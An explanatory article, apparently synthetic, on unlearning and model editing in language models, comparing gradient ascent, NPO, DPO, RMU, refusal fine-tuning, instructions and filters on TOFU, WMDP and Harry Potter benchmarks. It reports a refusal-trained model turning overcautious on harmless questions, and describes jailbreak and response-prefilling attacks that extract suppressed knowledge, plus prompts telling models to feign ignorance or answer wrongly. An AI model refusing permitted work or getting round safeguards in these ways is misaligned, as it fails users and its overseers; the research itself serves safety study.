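# Fine-tuning and prompting as baselines for machine unlearning and model editing

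## What are unlearning and model editing, and what counts as a simple baseline?

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Model editing means trying to change a single fact in a trained model while leaving everything else as it was. Both are hard because a neural network stores what it has learned across millions or billions of numerical weights, with no entry that an engineer could look up and delete.

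Interest in unlearning came first from privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates this interest to about 2016, when the European Union's data protection regulation and its "right to be forgotten" raised the question of what a company should do with a model that had already learned from a person's data. Copyright and safety became motives too once language models and image generators could reproduce books, characters and instructions for dangerous work.

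For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write twenty questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned language models on them. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. One of the invented authors is the novelist Carmen Montenegro, and a fine-tuned model asked what she mostly writes answers historical fiction. If the model is meant to forget her, unlearning should remove this answer and the rest of her biography, but the model should still be able to answer questions about the other invented authors and about real ones.

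As an example of editing, consider a model whose training data ends early in 2024. It names Rishi Sunak as the prime minister of the United Kingdom, but after the July 2024 election the correct answer became Keir Starmer. An editing algorithm, called an editor, should make the model give the new answer to that question and to rewordings of it, and leave the answer to "Who was prime minister in 2023?" unchanged. Editing therefore has a target answer, while unlearning has none, because there is no correct new thing for the model to say about Montenegro. Maini and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, describing editing as a way to understand and manipulate models and unlearning as concerned with privacy. That seems a little narrow, since keeping facts up to date is an obvious use for an editor, but it explains why the two fields measure different things.

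### The retrained model as the standard

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the unlearning problem in its usual form. A model is first trained on a dataset $D$. The forget set $D_f \subset D$ contains the data whose knowledge should be removed, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ contains the rest, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The goal is a model that behaves like the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone.

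"Behaves like" needs tightening before anyone can prove anything about it. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so two runs on identical data end in different weights, and the comparison has to be between probability distributions over models. Write $A$ for the training algorithm and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. A common formal condition is that for every set $S$ of possible models

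$$\Pr[U(A(D), D_f) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_r) \in S] + \delta,$$

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact. Small positive values allow a small difference. The condition resembles differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence a result, and Maini and colleagues point out that it shares a drawback with it: given a finished model, it is hard to check.

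Retraining satisfies the condition trivially. It is also what everyone wants to avoid. Meta's Llama-2-7B, a small model by the standards of the field, took more than 184,000 hours of GPU time to train, whereas Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, needed about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning for their attempt to make it forget the Harry Potter novels. They describe their objective as approximately imitating a model retrained without the books, but they had no such model to compare with. The invented authors get around this problem. They enter the model only at the fine-tuning stage, so the reference costs no more than a second fine-tuning run on the retain set. (Strictly, then, the "retrained" model in that experiment is an ordinary pretrained model that has seen only the retain authors.)

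Most work on language models settles for the practical aim of stopping the model's outputs from revealing the knowledge. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, where the data no longer influence the weights, from suppression, where the system only becomes less likely to express some content. They observe that most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress content. When a method alters an existing model, removal takes the knowledge out of the weights, while suppression leaves it there unexpressed. The practical aim must also cover everything the model should keep. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question reveals nothing about Montenegro, and Zhang and colleagues use this case to show that a model can forget well while its general performance is worthless.

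The practical aim is weaker than the formal one for a prompt or a filter, but meeting the formal aim does not guarantee meeting the practical one. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A model retrained without any document that contains the number may still produce it, because the model has learned how phone numbers look in general. The retrained model is therefore a standard for the influence of data, but not for whether outputs are acceptable.

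A prompt or a filter can meet only the practical aim, because the formal condition is about the weights and neither technique changes them. The model is still the one trained on all of $D$, including the forget set. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested both techniques in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. They concede this limitation at the outset and argue that controlling the outputs can be enough when users see nothing else.

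An intermediate standard would require only that the outputs match those of the retrained model. An instruction might in principle meet this standard, but a filter that refuses does not. A model that was not trained on the name Carmen Montenegro will most likely guess that she writes romance or crime fiction. The filter returns a refusal instead, from which a user can infer that the name is being filtered. Thaker and colleagues accept that their filters, at least without more engineering, would fail a statistical comparison with the retrained model, but they reply that a realistic user does not have both models to compare.

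### The simple baselines

A simple baseline, as meant here, is a general-purpose technique applied to the same task as a specialized method. Someone with no theory of forgetting, and no view about where the network stores a fact, would still think of trying it. Papers on unlearning use "baseline" more broadly, for anything that a new method has to beat, and Maini and colleagues use it for all four of the unlearning algorithms they try.

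The obvious baseline for editing is plain fine-tuning, which trains the model for a few steps on the sentence naming the new prime minister. This takes little compute for one fact, but it can move the weights further than the fact requires and change other answers too. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far the weights can move or which layers can change, but it requires choosing that limit or those layers. Neither method guarantees that the old fact is gone. Training makes the new answer more probable than the old one, but the association with Sunak may well remain in the model.

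For unlearning, the counterpart is to train the model to decline. IDK fine-tuning replaces each answer in the forget set with "I don't know" or a similar phrase; Maini and colleagues used a hundred phrasings. Refusal training usually uses pairs of responses in which a refusal is marked as better than an answer. Both methods require questions on the topic, a short training run and, in practice, examples of questions that the model should still answer. Training changes the weights, but the objective depends only on the model's output, so a model can satisfy it by learning when to decline while the biography remains in the weights.

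The same suspicion applies to many specialized methods, which also fine-tune on forget-set text with an altered target. The boundary between these methods and simple baselines is therefore blurred. IDK fine-tuning could count as either, since *TOFU* lists it among the unlearning algorithms, but anyone who wanted to stop a chatbot from discussing a subject might try it first.

An instruction baseline needs no training. The operator puts text before every query telling the model to respond as if it had never known about the subject. This takes some trial and error over the wording and adds a few dozen words of input to each query. It works even when the operator cannot change the model's weights, but the model has to be good enough at following instructions to respond this way, and all the knowledge remains in the weights.

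A filter is a separate check on the question or the answer. It can range from a simple search for the names of the forgotten authors, through a small classifier trained for the purpose, to a second language model that reads each answer and replies yes or no. The name search takes almost no compute, while the second model adds a model call to each query. Here too the main model is unchanged, but the filter adds a record of the forget set to the system, because blocking material about Montenegro, for example, requires something that recognizes it. Bogen and colleagues argue that an operator who removed the character Spiderman from the model completely would still need a filter that had learned what he looks like.

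### Who holds the weights

Which of these baselines are admissible depends on what the user can get at.

Suppose first that users can reach the model only through an interface, such as a chat window or a programming interface (API). The operator controls everything between the user and the model, so it can use any of the simple baselines. Thaker and colleagues argue that for privacy, unlearning makes sense only in this setting, because once a developer has published the weights of a model that learned someone's data, releasing a later version cannot retract the data. They also assume a curious but honest user, who asks direct questions about the forgotten subject and does not construct prompts to break the protection.

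Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, consider a malicious user who wants help with a weapon. They argue for changing the weights because of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's refusals. A jailbreak can extract dangerous knowledge from a model that was only trained to refuse, but not from one that has lost the knowledge. The argument is sound if the method does remove the knowledge. Thaker and colleagues answered in 2024 that nobody had shown conclusively that fine-tuning protects forgotten data better than prompts or filters do, and much of the disagreement is about this point. Interfaces that let customers fine-tune the model add a further complication, because a customer's training data changes the weights while the operator's filter stays in place.

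Instructions and filters don't protect against users who hold the weights, because those users run the model on their own machines and can omit both. The changes made by refusal training and specialized unlearning are part of the weights, but so is any knowledge those methods left in place, and the user can examine the model's internal activations and train it further. Li and colleagues state that their unlearning method does not stop users of an open model from teaching it the hazardous material again. They propose providing access through an interface, with the unlearned model for the general public and the original for approved researchers.

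Whether a baseline is adequate depends on more than who has access to the model. If a statute required the removal of particular training data, even a perfect filter behind an interface would presumably not comply, as Bogen and colleagues note of suppression in general. Editing usually has no adversary, because the person who wants the model to name the new prime minister is also the person who runs it. An instruction that states the new fact is therefore a legitimate baseline wherever that person also controls the prompt.

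### The text benchmarks

A handful of datasets carry most of the comparisons between specialized methods and simple baselines on text.

Who's Harry Potter, from Eldan and Russinovich, consists of 300 prompts that GPT-4 wrote from passages of the novels. Some are questions or requests for a story, but many are sentences for the model to complete. The score reflects how much familiarity with the books the completion shows.

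TOFU contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about the 200 invented authors. Its forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors, with 40, 200 or 400 questions respectively. To detect damage to other knowledge, it also includes questions about real authors and general facts. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 100 and 117 of these, respectively.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge without publishing the dangerous knowledge itself. An unlearning method is supposed to use related documents, such as biology papers, rather than the questions, so the forgetting has to generalize from the documents to the questions.

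A model that refuses questions could appear to have the relevant knowledge under one scoring procedure but not under another. Li and colleagues count whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as its answer, so even a model trained to refuse gives one. In Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, an implementation in a public library of evaluations, the model writes out its answer, and a refusal is marked wrong because it contains no letter.

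MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to college biology, is the usual test of whether unlearning has damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep. A model that has lost only the targeted knowledge will score about as well after unlearning as it did before.

These datasets are old for the field but still used. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models, and *ICCU* (2026) uses TOFU and WMDP, and MMLU to measure general ability.

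Model editing has its own two benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of factual questions with answers, and researchers test whether an edit carries over to rewordings of each question. CounterFact contains deliberately false statements, such as one that puts a landmark in the wrong city, so that a model cannot pass by already knowing the answer. It also includes prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not change.

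## What do unlearning methods and refusal baselines train a model to do?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights step by step so as to lower a loss, a number computed from the model's behaviour on a set of examples. Unlearning methods differ mainly in which loss they use. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big].$$

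Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for its answer in the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over a set of examples. The forget loss $\ell_f$ applies to the forget set and the retain loss $\ell_r$ to the retain set. The factor $\lambda \ge 0$ scales the retain loss.

The model assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. An answer is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so this probability is a product with one factor per token, and its logarithm is a sum. The corresponding probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which makes $y$ more probable.

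### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Gradient ascent uses the ordinary loss with the sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

Lowering this loss makes the forget-set answers less probable. Training on the forget set raised their log-probabilities, so steps in the opposite direction should roughly undo it. The method is crude, but *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts it among the most widely adopted unlearning methods.

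Gradient ascent used alone ruins the model. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on TOFU, general performance soon fell to zero and the answers turned into gibberish. The model briefly became more like the retrained model, then less like it. They call this catastrophic collapse and attribute it to the size of the steps. In their toy example, a simple classifier gives probability $p$ to the forget-set label, and the gradient acting on that label's score is proportional to $1-p$. Ordinary training raises $p$, which shrinks this factor toward 0 and lets learning settle, whereas gradient ascent lowers $p$, so the factor grows toward 1 and stays there. The steps are largest once the model has already forgotten the example, and the loss never stops them because $\log p$ has no lower bound. Since the same weights produce every other answer, these steps damage those answers too.

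A probability of zero isn't the right target either. A retrained model would still give some probability to the answer that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, since many novelists do. Gradient ascent lowers the probability to around that level and then keeps lowering it. Stopping early could prevent this, but the best stopping point on the smallest TOFU forget set was the sixth gradient step, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict it for other tasks.

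Gradient difference adds a retain term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The second part is ordinary training on the retain set, which limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause. The forget loss can still fall without limit while the retain loss cannot go below zero, so their sum has no minimum either. In a small synthetic classification task, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent drifted away from the retrained model on the retain data even with the retain loss included.

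### Training toward a refusal

IDK fine-tuning avoids the problem by never running training backwards. It trains in the usual way on the replacement answer, $\tilde y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y|x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

Both parts of the loss can't fall below zero, and the training steps shrink as the model approaches that limit. But the old answer doesn't appear in the forget part, so training affects it only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible replies must sum to one. The model can make "I don't know" more likely just by changing how its reply begins, so this loss hardly affects how the biography continues once it has started.

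Measurements in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) fit this account. The researchers trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with several methods on 100 harmful requests, and tracked the perplexity of harmful answers written by an uncensored model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token, so a value near 1 means that the text is highly predictable to the model. Fine-tuning on written refusals, which is IDK fine-tuning with different wording, raised Llama's perplexity only from 1.80 to 1.82. A change at the first token alone would have a similarly small effect, because in a 300-token answer even a fall of 5 in that token's log-probability raises the perplexity by less than 2%. When the researchers forced the reply to open with the first words of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded on 93% of the requests, against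 91% for the model without the refusal training.

Refusal training by direct preference optimization (DPO) does include the old answer. Each example has a preferred answer $y_w$, here the refusal, and a rejected answer $y_l$, here the real answer. The loss, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right],$$

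where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta > 0$ is a setting. In words, training should raise the refusal, relative to where it started, by more than it raises the answer.

The ratios to the reference model come from a short derivation. Developers had been training chatbots on human preferences in two stages: first fit a reward model to people's choices, then train the chatbot for high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the best chatbot under that penalty satisfies

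$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. A standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers one answer to another equal to $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves exactly the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The reward model is no longer needed, because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the log-ratio serves as an implicit reward.

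The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall a long way while the old answer stays nearly as probable as before. Whether the old answer stays probable depends on $\beta$. The gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{gap})$, so with a large $\beta$ even a modest gap nearly stops training. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Llama with DPO, the perplexity of the harmful answers rose to 2.71 with a large $\beta$ and to 1.38 million with a small one. They therefore class DPO with a small $\beta$ as an unlearning method, although it trains on the ordinary pairs of refusals and answers.

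Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, so a model that chose every token uniformly at random would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The second figure is ten times worse, so training has steered the model away from that text rather than simply leaving it ignorant of the answer. The model also became overcautious, refusing 35.6% of a set of harmless questions chosen to sound dangerous, compared with 4.4% after plain fine-tuning on refusals.

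### Negative preference optimization is DPO without the refusal

Zhang and colleagues obtained negative preference optimization (NPO) by treating each forget-set answer as a rejected answer with no preferred one beside it. They deleted the $y_w$ term from the DPO loss and rescaled the rest. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the current probability of the answer divided by its original probability. What remains inside $\sigma$ is then $-\beta \log r$, and because $-\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)$ equals $\log(1 + r^\beta)$, the loss is

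$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big].$$

The factor $2/\beta$ only rescales the loss. With the same retain term added to both, refusal training by DPO therefore differs from unlearning by NPO only in having a term that trains the model to give a refusal instead.

The gradient shows why NPO doesn't collapse the way gradient ascent does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta + 1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

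The last factor is the gradient used in gradient ascent. NPO multiplies it by a weight that depends, for each example, on how far the answer's probability has already fallen. At the start, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the answer's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats (units of natural logarithm), then $r^\beta = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and the weight is $0.271/1.135 \approx 0.24$. A fall of 20 nats makes the answer about 485 million times less likely, but for a 40-token answer this requires only a drop of about 40% in each token's probability.

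| Fall in log-probability (nats) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | below 0.0001 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | below 0.0001 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 | below 0.0001 |

As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weights approach 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent, which Zhang and colleagues also prove. With a large $\beta$, training on an example nearly stops once its probability has dropped slightly.

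The weighting slows the divergence, but the loss still approaches its minimum of zero only as $r$ goes to zero, and it has no term for the probability that a retrained model would give. For logistic regression, under conditions that limit overlap between the forget examples, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 makes the distance about ten times larger under gradient ascent, while under NPO it adds only about as much as going from 10 to 100 did. The proof doesn't cover language models, but the TOFU runs looked similar, with NPO's resemblance to the retrained model levelling off after several passes through the data instead of dropping sharply.

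DPO has a protective weight of the same kind, and *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that removing it can cause the model to degenerate. A refusal baseline trained with DPO therefore already has the weight that distinguishes NPO from gradient ascent.

Deleting the term changes the model's output. DPO and IDK fine-tuning both specify a replacement answer, so the model produces a fluent refusal. NPO lowers the probability of the true answer without specifying what should replace it. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues print, NPO with a retain term gives a wrong answer in the same sentence pattern as the right one, while models trained with IDK or DPO tended to say "I don't know" even to commonsense questions. Fan and colleagues also found NPO models that kept repeating the same text. A fluent wrong guess is the better result if the aim is to imitate a retrained model, but most people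 would presumably prefer a refusal from a product that should not discuss weapons. Zhang, Yang and colleagues train for refusal by adding a separate term for it, and another for the retain set, to an NPO-style loss.

### SimNPO drops the reference model

Fan and colleagues object to NPO's use of the original model as the reference model. NPO measures forgetting by how far an answer's probability has fallen relative to its starting value. If the model has memorized one answer almost perfectly and barely learned another, NPO counts equal relative falls as equal progress, although the second answer may have needed little or no unlearning. Early NPO also behaves much like gradient ascent, because unlearning starts from the reference model, so $r$ and the weights are initially close to 1 for every example.

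Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\right)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\gamma \ge 0$ is a margin that Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. With $\gamma = 0$ the weight on the gradient becomes

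$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}.$$

The quantity $\pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ is the typical probability of one token. If $\beta = 1$ and two answers of equal length have typical token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first fraction is 0.95 for the well-remembered answer and 0.18 for the other, whereas NPO would start both at 1. SimNPO therefore pushes about five times harder, from the first step, on the answer that more needs unlearning.

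Dividing by length rests on the assumption that longer answers are easier to unlearn. Fan and colleagues support this by splitting the TOFU forget set by answer length and comparing forget quality, a statistical measure of closeness to the retrained model on which 1 is best. NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter half. Fan and colleagues also found that NPO was weaker on short sequences in a synthetic task, where a small GPT-2 model learned random walks among numbered states and then had to forget some of them. Neither test shows that length predicts difficulty for other kinds of text, such as biology papers. Like NPO, SimNPO doesn't specify what the model should output instead of the forgotten answer.

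### RMU works on hidden states

All the losses so far act on the probabilities of whole answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, acts inside the network. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers build on. Li and colleagues pick a layer $\ell$. They write $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ for the hidden state of token $t$ there in the model under training and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the same state in the original model. The loss is

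$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|_2^2\right].$$

The texts $x_f$ and $x_r$ come from the forget and retain data and have $L_f$ and $L_r$ tokens. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector with non-negative entries, drawn once and then kept fixed, $c$ sets the target vector's length, and $\alpha$ weights the retain part. The first part of the loss pushes the activations of every token in hazardous text toward the same arbitrary point, and the second keeps the activations of tokens in harmless text where they were. Li and colleagues update only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, which saves memory on large models.

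They chose a large $c$ because in their experiments unusually long hidden states in early layers left the later layers unable to process the text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive variant that makes the target's length proportional to that of the original hidden state instead of using a fixed $c$.

RMU needs only documents, so it suits WMDP. Its forget loss also avoids the runaway of gradient ascent without any special weighting, because the squared distance to a fixed point has its minimum at a finite point and the gradient shrinks as training approaches it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes NPO, which operates on outputs, from RMU, which operates on internal representations. But RMU specifies the output no more than NPO does, and the result can be cruder. When Li and colleagues attacked an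 unlearned model with automatically optimized prompts, it still produced gibberish after 2,500 optimization steps, whereas a retrained model would write sentences.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) makes a related criticism of RMU, which it calls one of the most widely used methods. RMU collapses the hidden states of all forget text at one layer to a single point, so that layer loses every distinction within the text, including harmless ones. The paper proposes an alternative, PINT, which requires only that the hidden state carry no information about the next token. It proves that RMU's forget loss, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on PINT's. Driving RMU's loss to zero would therefore also satisfy PINT, but would remove more information than PINT requires.

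### What the retain term protects

Every method described here can take a retain term, and the good results nearly always involve one. The term is usually ordinary training on retain-set answers. *Beyond Forgetting* instead penalizes changes in the model's predictions on retain text, measured by squared error or by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. RMU penalizes changes in hidden states. Training on answers can improve the model on the retain set, whereas penalizing changes preserves its existing behavior, including its mistakes.

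A retain term directly protects only what is in the retain data, and other knowledge is preserved to the extent that it resembles that data. TOFU supplies suitable retain data, with 180 or more authors whose biographies look just like the forgotten ones. Hazardous knowledge has no such ready-made set. Li and colleagues assembled biology and cybersecurity texts for the purpose but got better results with general Wikipedia articles, because retain text close to the forget text taught the model the removed material again. As a result, RMU also unintentionally removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

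The weight on the retain term affects the model's behavior on the forget set as well as its general performance. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight from 0 to 5 for NPO. General performance rose across the whole range, while resemblance to the retrained model on the forget set rose up to a weight of 2 and then fell. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while the NPO term removes the fact, and that the combination resembles a retrained model's wrong guesses.

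This is why a baseline without a retain term is an unfair comparator. In one table by Fan and colleagues, general performance on TOFU is 0.00 after gradient ascent alone, 0.56 after gradient difference and 0.57 after NPO with a retain term. Someone who compared only the first and the last would credit NPO with rescuing the model, when the retain term accounts for practically the whole difference on that measure. (NPO's real advantage over gradient difference in that table is in forgetting.)

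Refusal baselines also need harmless examples in their training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained only on refusals to the forget set may begin to refuse harmless questions, because its training includes no examples of questions it should answer. A specialized method with a retain set would then look more precise than refusal training merely because it had trained on harmless questions. The researchers mixed 1,000 ordinary dialogues into the training data for every method they tested, and they fine-tuned the undefended comparison model on those dialogues too.

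## Can an instruction or a filter match unlearning by fine-tuning?

If an instruction or a filter does as well as the methods above, training with those methods has added no benefit that the benchmarks can detect. Thaker and colleagues started this comparison in 2024 with tests on Who's Harry Potter, TOFU and WMDP. They assumed an honest but curious user, so their results describe only ordinary use. They also used generic instructions instead of fitting them to each model, so their results probably understate what a careful operator could achieve.

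### Telling a model to forget Harry Potter

Thaker and colleagues instructed the model to answer without knowledge of the novels, "as if you never knew about it", and not to mention having unlearned anything. GPT-4 then graded the replies to the 300 prompts from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the model that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned, the instruction halved the familiarity score, but 20 steps of their fine-tuning lowered it further. Llama-2-13B with the instruction outperformed the 7B model after those 20 steps, and GPT-4 with the instruction outperformed every Llama-2 model, fine-tuned or not. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a prompted large model and a fine-tuned small one aren't directly comparable, but the trend suggests that the instruction works better on models that are better at following instructions.

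The failures of the small model, Llama-2-7B, look like unconvincing attempts to feign ignorance. Given a sentence about a potion that lets the drinker take on another person's appearance, it replied that it wasn't sure it had ever heard of such a thing, and then named the Polyjuice Potion. GPT-4 got its low familiarity score largely by refusing to answer.

Thaker and colleagues cite one independent check, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), in which Lynch and colleagues briefly tried a prompt on the same benchmark and got a similar result on a Llama 7B model. Lynch and colleagues' scores differed slightly from Thaker and colleagues', possibly because they used a different grading model. They didn't try stronger models or the other two benchmarks.

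The instruction also affected questions unrelated to Harry Potter. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, whereas 120 steps of fine-tuning left it at 0.557. Guessing among HellaSwag's four continuations would score 0.25, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the lower score. The instruction must have made the model systematically favor wrong continuations, which fits Thaker and colleagues' view that these models are very sensitive to how a question is put. The instruction also lowered accuracy on a set of easy science questions from 0.744 to 0.639, but made little difference on two other tests. An operator could avoid the damage by adding the instruction only to queries about Harry Potter, but would need a filter to identify them.

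### A list of names is enough on TOFU

On TOFU, the instruction made no difference to the answers. Thaker and colleagues don't explain why, but they note that the fine-tuned model had generally memorized the answers verbatim. Anything in the prompt besides the question may have little effect on a model trained so heavily to recite answers.

They then tried output filters, which check each answer and replace it with a fixed refusal if it concerns a forgotten author. The table gives the fraction of forget-set questions the system refused and the fraction of retain-set questions it answered correctly, for forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors.

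| Filter | 1%: forget | 1%: retain | 5%: forget | 5%: retain | 10%: forget | 10%: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked yes or no | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.995 |
| Llama-2-7B, asked yes or no | 0.825 | 0.753 | 0.995 | 0.099 | 0.925 | 0.212 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Search for author names | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 |

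GPT-4 wrote the dataset, so its good result isn't surprising. A hospital could also hardly send patient data to an outside company's model for checking. Llama-2-7B worked with two names on the list but blocked about 90% of the permitted answers when there were ten. Training a single extra layer on top of the frozen Llama model, which fits on one GPU, solved that problem.

The name search has the best retention throughout because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author and concerns only that author. Searching for "Carmen Montenegro" is therefore enough to tell whether a question is in the forget set. In a real request, the hard part for a filter is deciding which questions involve the forgotten material, and TOFU hardly tests this. Thaker and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need less trivial dependencies between their entries. A question about a retained author whose mentor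 was a forgotten author would have such a dependency. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) assumes that its filter baseline on TOFU is perfect and rejects any query containing a forgotten author's name.

The same weakness can make fine-tuning look more effective than it is, because a model could learn to react to the name while retaining the biography. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite the TOFU questions without the names. In a question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, GPT-4o replaced the name with a description of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B answered "civil engineer" to both versions. A name search would miss the rewritten exchange, since the name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

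With 10% of the authors marked for forgetting, the original model leaked the target information on 98% of direct questions and 16% of indirect ones. After RMU, which scrambles hidden states on forget-set text, it leaked on 4% and 15%. RMU therefore stopped the model from answering most questions that named the author but barely reduced indirect leakage. NPO cut indirect leakage to 3%, but the score on the retained authors dropped from 0.995 to 0.486. A model trained only on the retained authors leaked on 24% of direct questions and 4% of indirect ones, presumably through lucky guesses.

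On this newer model, the instruction did reduce direct leakage, to 58.5%, but it raised leakage on indirect questions from 15.6% to 22.4%. Kim and colleagues don't explain the rise. One possible reason is that the instruction, which tells the model it knows nothing about a named author, gives it the name that the indirect question leaves out.

### Hazardous knowledge has no names to search for

For WMDP, the instruction was "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." An output filter would be useless here because the output is a single letter, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. Llama-2-7B first judged whether a question involved topics such as biology or computer science. If so, it judged whether the question would suit a general college exam. If the question was judged unsuitable, the main model received it with an instruction to give a random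 incorrect answer.

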